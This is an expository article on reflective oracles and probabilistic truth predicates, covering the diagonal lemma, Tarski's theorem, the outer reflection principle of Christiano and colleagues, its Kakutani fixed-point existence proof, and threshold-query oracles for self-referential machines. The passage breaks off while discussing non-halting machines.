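# Reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates: self-reference, probability thresholds and hierarchies

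## Self-reference, oracles and hierarchies: the background

Reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates are two constructions in mathematical logic that let a system answer questions about itself by giving probabilities. A probabilistic truth predicate is a symbol P in a formal language that stands for the probabilities of that language's sentences, including those that contain P. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that may themselves consult the oracle. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the foundations of AI safety, developed both between 2013 and 2015.

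Reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates each work around a limit that logicians found in the 1930s. Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Alan Turing's work on computing machines led to a parallel result, that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine ever halts. Adding an oracle, an outside source of answers, only moves the problem, because no machine with the oracle can decide halting for every machine with the same oracle. Both proofs build a sentence or program that refers to itself, so this section explains self-reference first.

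### How a sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself

Arithmetic is a language about numbers and has no obvious means of mentioning sentences. Kurt Gödel supplied one in 1931 by giving each symbol of the language its own number and combining the numbers in a string of symbols into a single number by a fixed mechanical rule. Each formula A then has a code, its Gödel number, written ⌜A⌝, and anyone who follows the rule can pass from formula to code and back. Operations on formulas become operations on numbers. For example, an arithmetical function takes the code of any formula to the code of its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* remarks that this should hardly surprise readers used to computers, which store everything as zeros and ones.

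Coding gives us formulas about formulas. A sentence about itself takes one more step, the diagonal lemma. Let F be a formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, and let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, expressing some property of numbers. The lemma states that there is a sentence D for which F proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

So D holds exactly when its own code has property A. The supplement *The Diagonalization Lemma* in the same encyclopedia gives the short proof step by step. Putting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the number x into the formula with code x gives a sentence whose code has property A". B(x) is a formula with one free variable, and it has a code, which we call k. D is the sentence B(k), which we get by putting k into B. By the definition of B, D holds exactly when putting k into the formula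 with code k gives a sentence whose code has property A. Since the formula with code k is B, that sentence is D.

The lemma gives a provable equivalence, so the two sides have the same truth value, but it does not show that they have the same meaning. The common gloss "D says of itself that it has property A" is therefore slightly wrong, though convenient. *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* puts the point differently, granting that the sentence refers to itself, but by description rather than by name, much as "the only sentence in bold on this page" might pick out the sentence in which it appears.

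### The liar and Tarski's theorem

The liar sentence is "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then things are as it states, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it states, so it is true. Self-reference alone doesn't cause the contradiction, because the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can be considered either true or not true without contradiction.

Tarski's theorem is the liar in arithmetic. Suppose a theory has a predicate T meant to express truth. Tarski held that any adequate account of truth must yield, for every sentence φ, the equivalence

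φ ↔ T(⌜φ⌝),

which goes by the name of schema T. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and so on for each sentence of the language. Now apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not T(x)". It yields a sentence λ for which the theory proves λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). Schema T, applied to λ, gives λ ↔ T(⌜λ⌝). Put the two together and the theory proves T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction. Hence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states the result, any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains schema T is inconsistent. The same argument shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic.

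### Machines, oracles and the liar as a program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules, an unlimited tape to write on, and no limit on time. Some Turing machines finish and leave an output, while others run forever. A probabilistic machine can also flip coins, so it has a probability of producing each output instead of one fixed result. An oracle machine can also put questions to an external source of answers, called an oracle. The oracle is hypothetical, and is used to work out what would follow if certain answers were available. For example, a halting oracle correctly states whether any given ordinary Turing machine halts.

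Programs, like sentences, can refer to themselves. By Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, for any computation on source code, there is a program that performs it on its own source code. One can build such a program from a block of instructions and a block of data that encodes them. When the instructions run, they write out the data twice, once as the data block and once decoded as the instructions, which together make up the program's complete source code. The same method lets two programs contain each other's source code, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use in *Reflective Oracles* to set up games between programs.

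Suppose now that some oracle O correctly predicts the output of every oracle machine that uses O and is certain to halt with 0 or 1. Write a machine L that does the following:

1. It obtains its own source code, by Kleene's theorem.
2. It submits that code to O and receives a prediction, 0 or 1.
3. It outputs the other number.

L makes one query and stops, so it falls within the class that O is supposed to handle. L outputs 0 if O predicts 1, and 1 if O predicts 0. O is wrong either way, so no such oracle exists. L is the liar sentence rewritten as a program, with "will output 1" in place of "is true".

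Fallenstein and colleagues show the same obstacle in a children's game. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, both fall into an infinite loop. Simply assuming that each predicts correctly leads to a contradiction, because if the first player chooses heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first would have chosen tails too. Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help, because the oracle lets them predict ordinary Turing machines, not opponents that also have a halting oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who recognized in 1987 that a machine generally can't both predict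 its opponents perfectly and take part in the game.

### The usual remedy: only speak about lower levels

The standard response is to forbid the loop by using a hierarchy of languages. The first language, L₀, has no truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate T₀ that applies only to sentences of L₀, L₂ adds a predicate T₁ for sentences of L₁, and so on. One can still build a liar sentence from T₀, but it belongs to L₁ because it contains T₀, and schema T for T₀ covers only sentences of L₀, so no contradiction follows. The liar sentence is true, since T₀ doesn't hold of it, and T₁ does hold of it.

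Ordinary arithmetic contains a hierarchy of this kind. Its formulas can be classified by how many alternating blocks of "for all" and "there exists" they begin with, and Πₙ is the class of formulas with n blocks, starting with "for all". For each fixed n, arithmetic can define truth for the sentences in Πₙ (*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, 2020), but no single definition works for every n.

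Oracles form much the same kind of hierarchy. The halting oracle decides which ordinary machines halt, a stronger oracle decides which machines using the halting oracle halt, and so on. Each step up, called a Turing jump, gives a strictly more powerful oracle, but no oracle in the hierarchy decides halting for the machines that use it.

The hierarchy is enough for many purposes, but it can't put two parties on an equal footing. For each player in Matching Pennies to predict the other, each would need an oracle one level above the other's, which is impossible. Fallenstein (2014) makes the same objection to AIXI in *Topological truth predicates*. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent that treats its surroundings as an unknown program. It is more powerful than any environment it can consider, so it can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI.

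Logicians can also keep one language and let sentences such as the liar be neither true nor false. MIRI's excerpt from the first paper on probabilistic truth predicates, in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, calls this "somewhat unsatisfying" because no predicate in such a language tests whether a sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many sentences are undefined.

### Probabilities, and equations that have solutions

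Game theory had long since dealt with Matching Pennies differently. No pair of definite choices is stable, but if both players flip a fair coin, neither can do better by changing. A set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone is a Nash equilibrium, and a strategy that leaves the choice to chance is a mixed one. The remedy for the liar machine has the same shape. Let the oracle answer at random, and write x for the probability that it answers 1. L outputs the opposite of what it hears, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If we ask that the oracle's answers have the same distribution as L's outputs, we need

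x = 1 − x.

When x can only be 0 or 1, the equation x = 1 − x expresses the liar paradox and has no solution, because the function 1 − x swaps the two values. If x can instead be any number from 0 to 1, the solution is x = 1/2. This is a fixed point of the function, a value that the function returns unchanged. The truth-teller gives the equation x = x, which every number solves.

One can solve this example by inspection, but a whole language, in which infinitely many sentences refer to one another, requires a theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function (one without jumps) from a closed, bounded, convex region of ordinary space into itself leaves at least one point where it is. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On the interval from 0 to 1, the theorem holds because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square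 to the right edge has to meet the diagonal somewhere. The set {0, 1} lacks the points in between, so a function can swap 0 and 1 and leave neither fixed, which is what happens with the liar sentence.

Brouwer's theorem is not quite enough, because it requires a continuous function, and the answer to a yes-or-no question about a probability changes abruptly at the threshold. Consider a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.5". It comes from the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2013 post on the first probabilistic truth predicate, where it is used to show that P cannot take only the values 0 and 1. If P gives G probability 0, then G is true and should have probability 1, and if P gives it 1, then G is false and should have probability 0. Intermediate values also fail if we require the probability of G to equal its truth value exactly. If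 P gives G probability x, the truth value is 1 when x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no x equals the truth value it produces.

Shizuo Kakutani's theorem deals with leaps by letting a function return a set of permitted values in place of a single one. Suppose that

- the domain is non-empty, convex and compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded);
- the set assigned to each point is a non-empty, convex part of that domain;
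- the graph is closed, which means that if permitted pairs of point and value approach a limit, the limit is a permitted pair as well.

Then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. For G, assign {1} to every x below 0.5, {0} to every x above it, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 to 0.5. The interval at 0.5 closes the break in the graph, and 0.5 lies in its own set. However, the construction no longer requires a particular answer exactly at the threshold. An extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions makes it possible to treat all sentences, or all machines, at once. Kakutani's theorem is also the usual way to prove that Nash equilibria exist, and the resemblance is deliberate, since Fallenstein took mixed strategies as a model.

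Both theorems guarantee that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique. Neither gives a general procedure for computing it.

Probabilities alone do not avoid Tarski's theorem either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's well-known framework, in which every purely arithmetical sentence has probability 1 if it is true of the natural numbers and 0 if it is false. If a formula of arithmetic could define such a probability function, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Any probability function that arithmetic can define must therefore give some true sentence a probability below 1. Combining intermediate probabilities with some slack at the thresholds avoids the paradox.

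### From the 2013 draft to reflective oracles

Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, came to a week-long MIRI workshop with the idea of a probability function that refers to itself and a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a function exists. The participants wanted to know how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons with equally strong mathematics, given that a formal system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. By Yudkowsky's account, they spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, and a day after the workshop was due to end they had one that seemed to work. MIRI released the draft, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, in March 2013. One early reader objected that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial. Christiano's group had left out a prime mark, so the theorem as stated covered only sentences of the original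 language, without P, but the proof did establish the stronger claim. Christiano lectured on the result at Harvard that October, and MIRI posted the talk as *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

On 15 November 2014 Benya Fallenstein published *Topological truth predicates*, which names Christiano's work and game theory as its two inspirations. Fallenstein's predicate takes two mutually exclusive sentences, φ and ψ, and returns 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and any number in between if neither is. This behavior is guaranteed only for sentences that stay true under small changes in the predicate's own values, a condition that excludes the liar sentence.

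Christiano replied under the post that few people would be able to follow it in that form. He instead proposed an oracle for probabilistic machines, an idea he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April. Given a machine M and a number n, his oracle estimates the probability that M outputs 1, and the estimate is accurate to within 1/n when M is sure to output 0 or 1. M may use the same oracle. Another commenter asked how Fallenstein's predicate compared with Christiano's earlier probabilistic logic, and whether one satisfied consistency axioms that the other did not, but nobody answered under the post.

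Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano adopted the oracle version, which replaced the numerical estimate with a yes-or-no comparison against a threshold. MIRI announced their paper in April 2015 in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, along with a companion paper by Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor. The companion paper uses reflective oracles to build versions of AIXI that can reason about environments containing reasoners as powerful as themselves. A shorter version of the oracle paper went to a logic conference in Taipei that October.

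## A probability predicate that can speak about itself

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, 2013 draft) shows that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences, and that these probabilities can describe themselves accurately to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. The construction starts with sentences that don't mention probability, then adds self-reference.

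### Coherent probabilities

Let L be a language with enough arithmetic to code its own sentences, and let T be a consistent theory in L, such as the usual axioms of set theory. These axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A model of T is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms of T hold, and every sentence of L is either true or false in it. The continuum hypothesis is true in some models of set theory and false in others.

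Now suppose someone draws a model at random, following some probability distribution μ. We can let the probability of a sentence φ be the chance of drawing a model in which φ is true:

P(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}).

An assignment P of numbers to sentences is coherent if there is a probability distribution μ over models such that P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a model drawn from μ. If the continuum hypothesis is true in three of every ten models drawn, on average, then P assigns it probability 0.3 and its negation 0.7. Their conjunction gets 0, because no model makes both true. If every model drawn is a model of T, then every theorem of T has probability 1.

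Coherence also has a test that mentions only sentences. *Logical Induction* (2016) credits it to Haim Gaifman, who showed in 1964 that an assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 comes from a random draw as long as, for all φ and ψ:

- if T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if T refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0;
- if T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

A random draw clearly meets these conditions. More surprisingly, any numbers that meet them must come from such a draw. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* goes through the argument, which builds a theory by a series of coin flips. We list all the sentences of the language and go through them in order. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence open, we flip a coin, weighted by the sentence's probability given those choices, to decide whether to add the sentence or its negation. After the whole infinite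 list, the theory is consistent and decides every sentence, so by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model.

We still need to check that φ ends up in this random theory with probability P(φ). Each flip may raise or lower the conditional probability of φ, but the average over the two outcomes equals the value before the flip. The average therefore stays at P(φ) after every flip. Once the procedure has decided φ, its conditional probability is either 1, meaning φ is in the theory, or 0, so the chance that it is 1 is P(φ).

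Christiano and colleagues used a slightly different list of conditions, with the rule P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) in place of the rule for sums. Readers commenting on the *Walkthrough* noticed that these conditions don't guarantee that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ", even though the two are logically equivalent. Requiring equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities fixes this, and it makes one of the original conditions, that contradictions have probability 0, redundant. If q is a contradiction, then "q and q" and "q and not q" are both equivalent to q, so the rule gives P(q) = P(q) + P(q), and P(q) is 0.

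### The outer reflection principle

Next, we add P to the language as a new symbol and call the extended language L′. The letter P now has two uses. P(φ) is the number that the assignment gives to the sentence φ, while P(⌜φ⌝), where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ, is an expression in L′ that can occur in sentences such as "P(⌜φ⌝) < 1/2". The value of this expression can differ between models. The assignment P must cover every sentence of L′, including those that contain the symbol.

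Coherence does not require the symbol to match the assignment. The *Walkthrough* points out that a coherent P can be wrong about its own values, for example by giving φ probability 1 and the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 1" probability 0.

The obvious way to connect them is to require, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b, that

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

In words, the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b exactly when the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. No coherent assignment meets this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H equivalent to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1". With a = −1, which excludes nothing, and b = 1, the requirement implies that P(H) < 1 exactly when the system assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1". Since that sentence is equivalent to H, P(H) < 1 exactly when P(H) = 1, which is a contradiction like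 the one in the liar paradox.

Christiano and colleagues kept one half of the requirement, the outer reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The reflection principle is a statement about P from outside L′, as *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* stresses, and the inner reflection principle, its counterpart inside L′, is an additional requirement. We can show from outside that P(H) = 1. If P(H) were below 1, the principle would make the system certain of H, so P(H) would be 1, a contradiction. The system is therefore certain of the false statement P(⌜H⌝) < 1. This doesn't violate the principle, which requires certainty about true statements of this form but doesn't guarantee that every such certainty is true.

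Still, the error is as small as an error can be, and the principle itself guarantees this. Suppose P(φ) lies outside the closed interval from a to b. Then it lies strictly below a or strictly above b, the system is certain of that, and so it gives probability 0 to the sentence "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b". Turned round, this means:

if P(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If the system assigns positive probability to the claim that a sentence's probability lies in a given closed interval, then the sentence's probability does lie in that interval. The system assigns probability 1 to the claim that H's probability is below 1, while H's actual probability is 1, the endpoint of that range.

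The inequalities must be strict. If the outer principle used ≤ in place of < throughout, we could set a equal to b. The principle would then make the system certain of the exact value of every rational probability, and a sentence such as H would again have no possible value. With strict inequalities, the system can be certain that a probability of 0.5 lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, or in any narrower interval around 0.5, but the principle never requires it to be certain that the value is exactly 0.5.

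Even a weak requirement that a probability predicate be exact about its own values can bring back the liar paradox. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate and adds the principle that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1", and suppose that λ has probability 1. By the added principle, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. But this statement is equivalent to the negation of λ, so the negation has probability 1 too, which is impossible. The axioms therefore prove that λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ. Since anything the axioms prove has probability 1, λ has probability 1, a contradiction.

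The sentence λ restates H. An assignment that obeys the outer principle avoids the contradiction because it does not satisfy the added principle. It assigns probability 1 to H and also to the claim that P(H) is not 1.

### A sentence with probability one half

The sentence G, which is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2", shows most clearly how the outer principle works. P(G) can be less than, equal to, or greater than 1/2.

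Suppose P(G) < 1/2. Then −1 < P(G) < 1/2, so by the outer principle the system assigns probability 1 to the sentence −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. This sentence implies P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1 by coherence. This contradicts the assumption that P(G) < 1/2.

Suppose instead that P(G) is above 1/2. Then 1/2 < P(G) < 2, so the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) is above 1/2. That statement contradicts G, so by coherence P(G) = 0, which contradicts the assumption.

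The only remaining value is P(G) = 1/2, which the argument does not rule out. No open interval that ends at 1/2 contains 1/2, so the outer principle does not require certainty that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2, or that it is above. The principle does apply to every open interval around 1/2, so the system is certain that P(⌜G⌝) lies within any standard margin of 1/2, such as between 0.4999 and 0.5001. However, it assigns probability 1/2 to the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2", because that sentence is equivalent to G.

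The same argument applies to thresholds other than 1/2. For any rational p above 0 and up to 1, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than p" must have probability exactly p. With p = 0.3, the system assigns probability 0.3 to the sentence's probability being below 0.3, and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more. With p = 1, the sentence is H.

G is either true or false in each model that one might draw, so a probability of 1/2 doesn't make it half true, and "G and not G" has probability 0. The liar also gets the value 1/2 in Łukasiewicz logic, a many-valued logic that *Infinitesimally False* discusses, but there the number is a degree of truth.

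In half of the models in the draw, P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2, yet the system assigns probability 1 to the statements that it is above 0.49, above 0.499 and so on without end. Ordinary probability distributions are countably additive, so if each statement in an infinite list has probability 1, the probability that they are all true together is also 1. These models must therefore contain a number that is below 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction. Logicians call such models nonstandard, meaning that they satisfy the axioms but have elements besides the familiar numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment that obeys the outer principle gives probability zero to the standard models, a result it credits to Fallenstein. The proof uses H, since the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜H⌝) is below 1 and also,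 for each ε, to the statement that it is above 1 − ε, and no ordinary number satisfies all of these statements.

This is a drawback for anyone who wants P to represent beliefs about the familiar natural numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* also shows how to avoid it. If we drop countable additivity and require only that the probabilities of finitely many exclusive cases add up, a version of the outer principle is compatible with drawing only from standard models. The system can then be certain of each bound 1 − ε without being certain of all of them at once.

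It is fair to ask how far any of this deserves the word "truth". Suppose P gives φ probability 1. By the outer principle, the system is also certain that P(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2, so it is certain of the equivalence

φ ↔ P(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2,

which is an instance of schema T with "has probability above 1/2" standing in for "is true". The same holds if φ has probability 0. The formula thus works as a truth predicate for every sentence that the system is certain about one way or the other, even if the sentence itself contains P, and nobody has to sort sentences into levels first. For other sentences it can fail. G is an example, because in every model in which G is true, P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2. The continuum hypothesis is another, if P gives it probability 0.3. The system is then certain that P(⌜φ⌝) is below 1/2, so schema T fails in the three models out of ten in which the hypothesis is true.

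In the introduction to the draft, which MIRI excerpted, Christiano and colleagues argue that little is lost by allowing intermediate values, because we have to treat most meaningful assertions as uncertain anyway. Their conclusion, which the *Walkthrough* quotes, goes further and calls Tarski's theorem "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision" that complete certainty requires. This is right about the liar, but P tracks truth only as far as T and the draw of models determine it, and the introduction's phrase "subjective probability" describes the construction better than the title does.

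### Why such an assignment exists

The argument about G shows what value P(G) must have if an assignment obeys the outer principle, but not that such an assignment exists. A more cleverly constructed sentence might still rule out every value. To deal with all sentences at once, Christiano and colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

An assignment gives each sentence of L′ a probability from 0 to 1, so it can be treated as a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence. The candidates form the set A of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. A sequence of assignments converges if the probability of each sentence converges.

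A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model, and we can interpret the symbol P in this model however we like because T has no axioms about P. The assignment that gives 1 to every sentence true in the model and 0 to every other sentence belongs to A. A is also convex. If we use a weighted coin to choose between two random draws of models, the result is another random draw, and its probabilities are a weighted average of the original two.

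A is a subset of the space of all points with coordinates from 0 to 1. That space is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which says that a product of any number of compact spaces is compact. So A is compact if it is closed, meaning that limits of members of A are also in A. The test for coherence by sentences shows that A is closed, because each of its conditions is an equation about a few probabilities. If an equation such as P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) holds all along a convergent sequence, it also holds in the limit.

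For any assignment P in A, let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that assign probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about P. These statements are the sentences "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" for each sentence φ and all rational a and b with a < P(φ) < b. The members of f(P) assign probability 1 to these truths about P, but they need not do the same for the corresponding truths about themselves. We want an assignment P that belongs to f(P), because this condition is equivalent to the outer reflection principle.

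Kakutani's theorem requires f(P) to be non-empty and convex for each P. To show that f(P) is non-empty, we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol as P itself, so that P(⌜φ⌝) has the value P(φ) in the model. All the statements in the collection are then true in this model. (The model might not contain the exact real number P(φ), but *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* avoids the problem by treating the symbol as a three-place relation, "the probability of φ lies between a and b", which doesn't require the model to contain that number.) The assignment that gives 1 to everything true in the model and 0 to everything false therefore belongs to f(P). It usually isn't P, since it takes only the values 0 and 1, so we don't yet have a solution. f(P) is convex because if two assignments both give a statement probability 1, so does any weighted average of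 them.

The last condition is that f has a closed graph. Suppose that assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). We have to show that Q belongs to f(P). Take any true statement a < P(φ) < b. Since Pₙ(φ) converges to P(φ) and the inequalities are strict, Pₙ(φ) also lies strictly between a and b from some n onwards. From then on, Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, so the limit Q does too.

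This step would fail with closed intervals. For example, let Pₙ(φ) be 1/2 + 1/n. The limit, 1/2, satisfies "at most 1/2", but no term of the sequence does, so the assignments Qₙ need not give that statement probability 1, and Q need not either. The proof therefore depends on the strict inequalities, which also block the liar paradox.

All the conditions now hold, so the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives an assignment P that belongs to f(P). P is coherent, assigns probability 1 to T, and satisfies the outer reflection principle for every sentence of L′. For G alone, f permits the same values as the set-valued function that illustrated Kakutani's theorem earlier. When P(G) is exactly 1/2, f permits every value from 0 to 1, because the symbol may take a value just below 1/2 in some models and not in others.

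### No algorithm and no unique answer

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but not how to calculate it. No program can calculate any coherent P that is certain of T, even if P is not required to describe itself. Suppose a program could compute P(φ) to within 1/4 for any sentence φ. Then we could write a program D like the liar machine L, but with the computed probability of "D outputs 1" in place of the oracle's prediction: D outputs 0 if the computed value is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, and T has enough arithmetic to prove the output of any program that finishes. The probability is therefore 1 if D outputs 1 and 0 if D outputs 0. In either case, the computed value is close enough to the probability that D would have to output the other number, which is a contradiction.

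How uncomputable P is depends partly on T. The existence proof works for any consistent theory in L, including one that has every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. With that T, P gives probability 1 to all arithmetical truths, and by the argument in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* no formula of arithmetic defines P. With a weaker T, P may give some true sentences a probability below 1, and then that argument no longer applies.

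There are also many assignments that obey the outer principle, partly for reasons unrelated to self-reference. If T is set theory, for example, we can fix the probability of the continuum hypothesis at 0.3, or equally well at 0.8, and run the same proof on the assignments that give it that value. This works because we can always mix a model in which the hypothesis is true with one in which it is false in the right proportion.

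Self-reference can allow a sentence more than one consistent probability. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) studied truth-teller sentences, which have the form "This sentence is probably true", and hoped to analyse them with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, a classical result about sentences that assert their own provability. Suppose J is equivalent to "P(⌜J⌝) > 1/2". If P(J) is above 1/2, the system must assign J probability 1, and if P(J) is below 1/2, it must assign J probability 0. Neither case leads to a conflict.

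The existence proof shows that both values occur in full solutions. The assignments in A that give J probability 1 form a smaller set that is still non-empty, convex and compact. If P is in this set, the system's true statements about P include "1/2 < P(⌜J⌝) < 2", so every assignment in f(P) also gives J probability 1 and is in the set. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a fixed point in the set. The same reasoning with probability 0 gives a different fixed point, which assigns J probability 0. Both fixed points satisfy the outer reflection principle for every sentence of L′, and neither the principle nor coherence singles out one of them.

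## Reflective oracles and their threshold queries

The assignment P gives probabilities to sentences, and a reflective oracle plays a similar role for programs. It answers yes-or-no questions about the probability that a program outputs 1, and the program can itself ask the same oracle such questions. A self-referential sentence such as G becomes a program that we can follow step by step, without involving nonstandard numbers.

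### The definition

Fallenstein and colleagues work with machines that can flip coins and call an oracle O. The coins can have any rational probability of heads, and O returns 0 or 1, possibly at random. A threshold query is a pair (M, p), where M is one of these machines and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It represents the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For now, M must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1.

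Write Pr(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. The oracle O is reflective if it obeys two rules for every threshold query:

- the rule for answer 1: if Pr(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- the rule for answer 0: if Pr(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

Since M can query O, the probability on the left of each rule can depend on the answers on the right. The rules are therefore conditions on all the oracle's answers together, so we can't fill in the answers one by one. Proving that some oracle meets these conditions requires a fixed-point theorem.

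Neither rule applies when Pr(M = 1) is exactly p. In this case, called a tie, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or choose at random with any probability. Ties can occur without self-reference. If C is a machine that flips a fair coin and outputs the result, a reflective oracle must answer 1 to (C, 0.4) and 0 to (C, 0.6), but it may give either answer to (C, 0.5). Because of ties, an answer of 1 shows only that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 shows only that it is at most p.

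Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query. Suppose the oracle returns 1 on (C, 0.5) with probability a. A machine that makes this query twice and outputs 1 if the answers differ will output 1 with probability 2a(1 − a). Because calls are independent, the probability of returning 1 on each query describes the oracle completely. Independence also means that a machine cannot obtain another machine's random answer by repeating its query, because the repeated call gets a fresh answer.

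### The liar and the truth-teller as machines

By Kleene's theorem, there is a machine L that asks about its own output and returns the opposite of the answer:

L() = 1 − O(L, 1/2).

Neither definite answer works, just as neither prediction worked for the first version of L. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn alongside one another, checks both cases.

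Every reflective oracle must answer (L, 1/2) with a fair coin flip, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below 1/2, then 1 − a is above 1/2, and the rule for answer 1 requires a = 1, a contradiction. If a is above 1/2, then 1 − a is below 1/2, and the rule for answer 0 requires a = 0, also a contradiction. If a = 1/2, then L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither rule applies and the oracle may flip a fair coin.

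The definition lets the oracle answer yes with any probability at a tie, but here only one probability produces the tie. The same argument works for other thresholds. If a machine returns the opposite of the oracle's answer to "do I output 1 with probability greater than p?", it must output 1 with probability p, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 1 − p. Similarly, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than p" must have probability p.

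The match is imperfect at p = 1, where the sentence is H and the assignment P is certain of something false. The corresponding machine always outputs 1, and the oracle always answers 0. That answer implies only that the machine's probability of outputting 1 is at most 1, which is true.

The truth-teller machine returns the oracle's answer unchanged. For a rational p strictly between 0 and 1, let

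T() = O(T, p),

where T now names a machine, not a theory. If the answer probability is a, then T also outputs 1 with probability a. There are three cases:

- If a > p, the rule for answer 1 requires a = 1. This is consistent, because 1 is greater than p.
- If a < p, the rule for answer 0 requires a = 0. This is consistent too, because 0 is less than p.
- If a = p, the query is a tie, and the oracle may answer 1 with probability p.

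So a can only be 0, p or 1, and only a = p is a tie. When a is 0 or 1, a rule fixes the oracle's answer, but the rule applies only because the oracle gives that answer. The definition therefore leaves some answers free at ties, and it can also allow several definite answers, each of which makes itself correct.

### Machines that may never halt

The rules above cover only machines that halt with probability 1. No oracle, even a randomized one, can satisfy them for all machines. Let W be a machine that queries the oracle on (W, 1/2) until it receives a 0, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability below 1, W eventually receives a 0 with probability 1, so it outputs 1 with probability 1. The rule for answer 1 then requires the oracle to always answer 1, a contradiction. If the oracle always answers 1, W runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0. The rule for answer 0 then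 requires the oracle to always answer 0, which is also a contradiction.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid this by changing the rule for answer 0 so that it depends on how often M outputs 0:

if Pr(M = 0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

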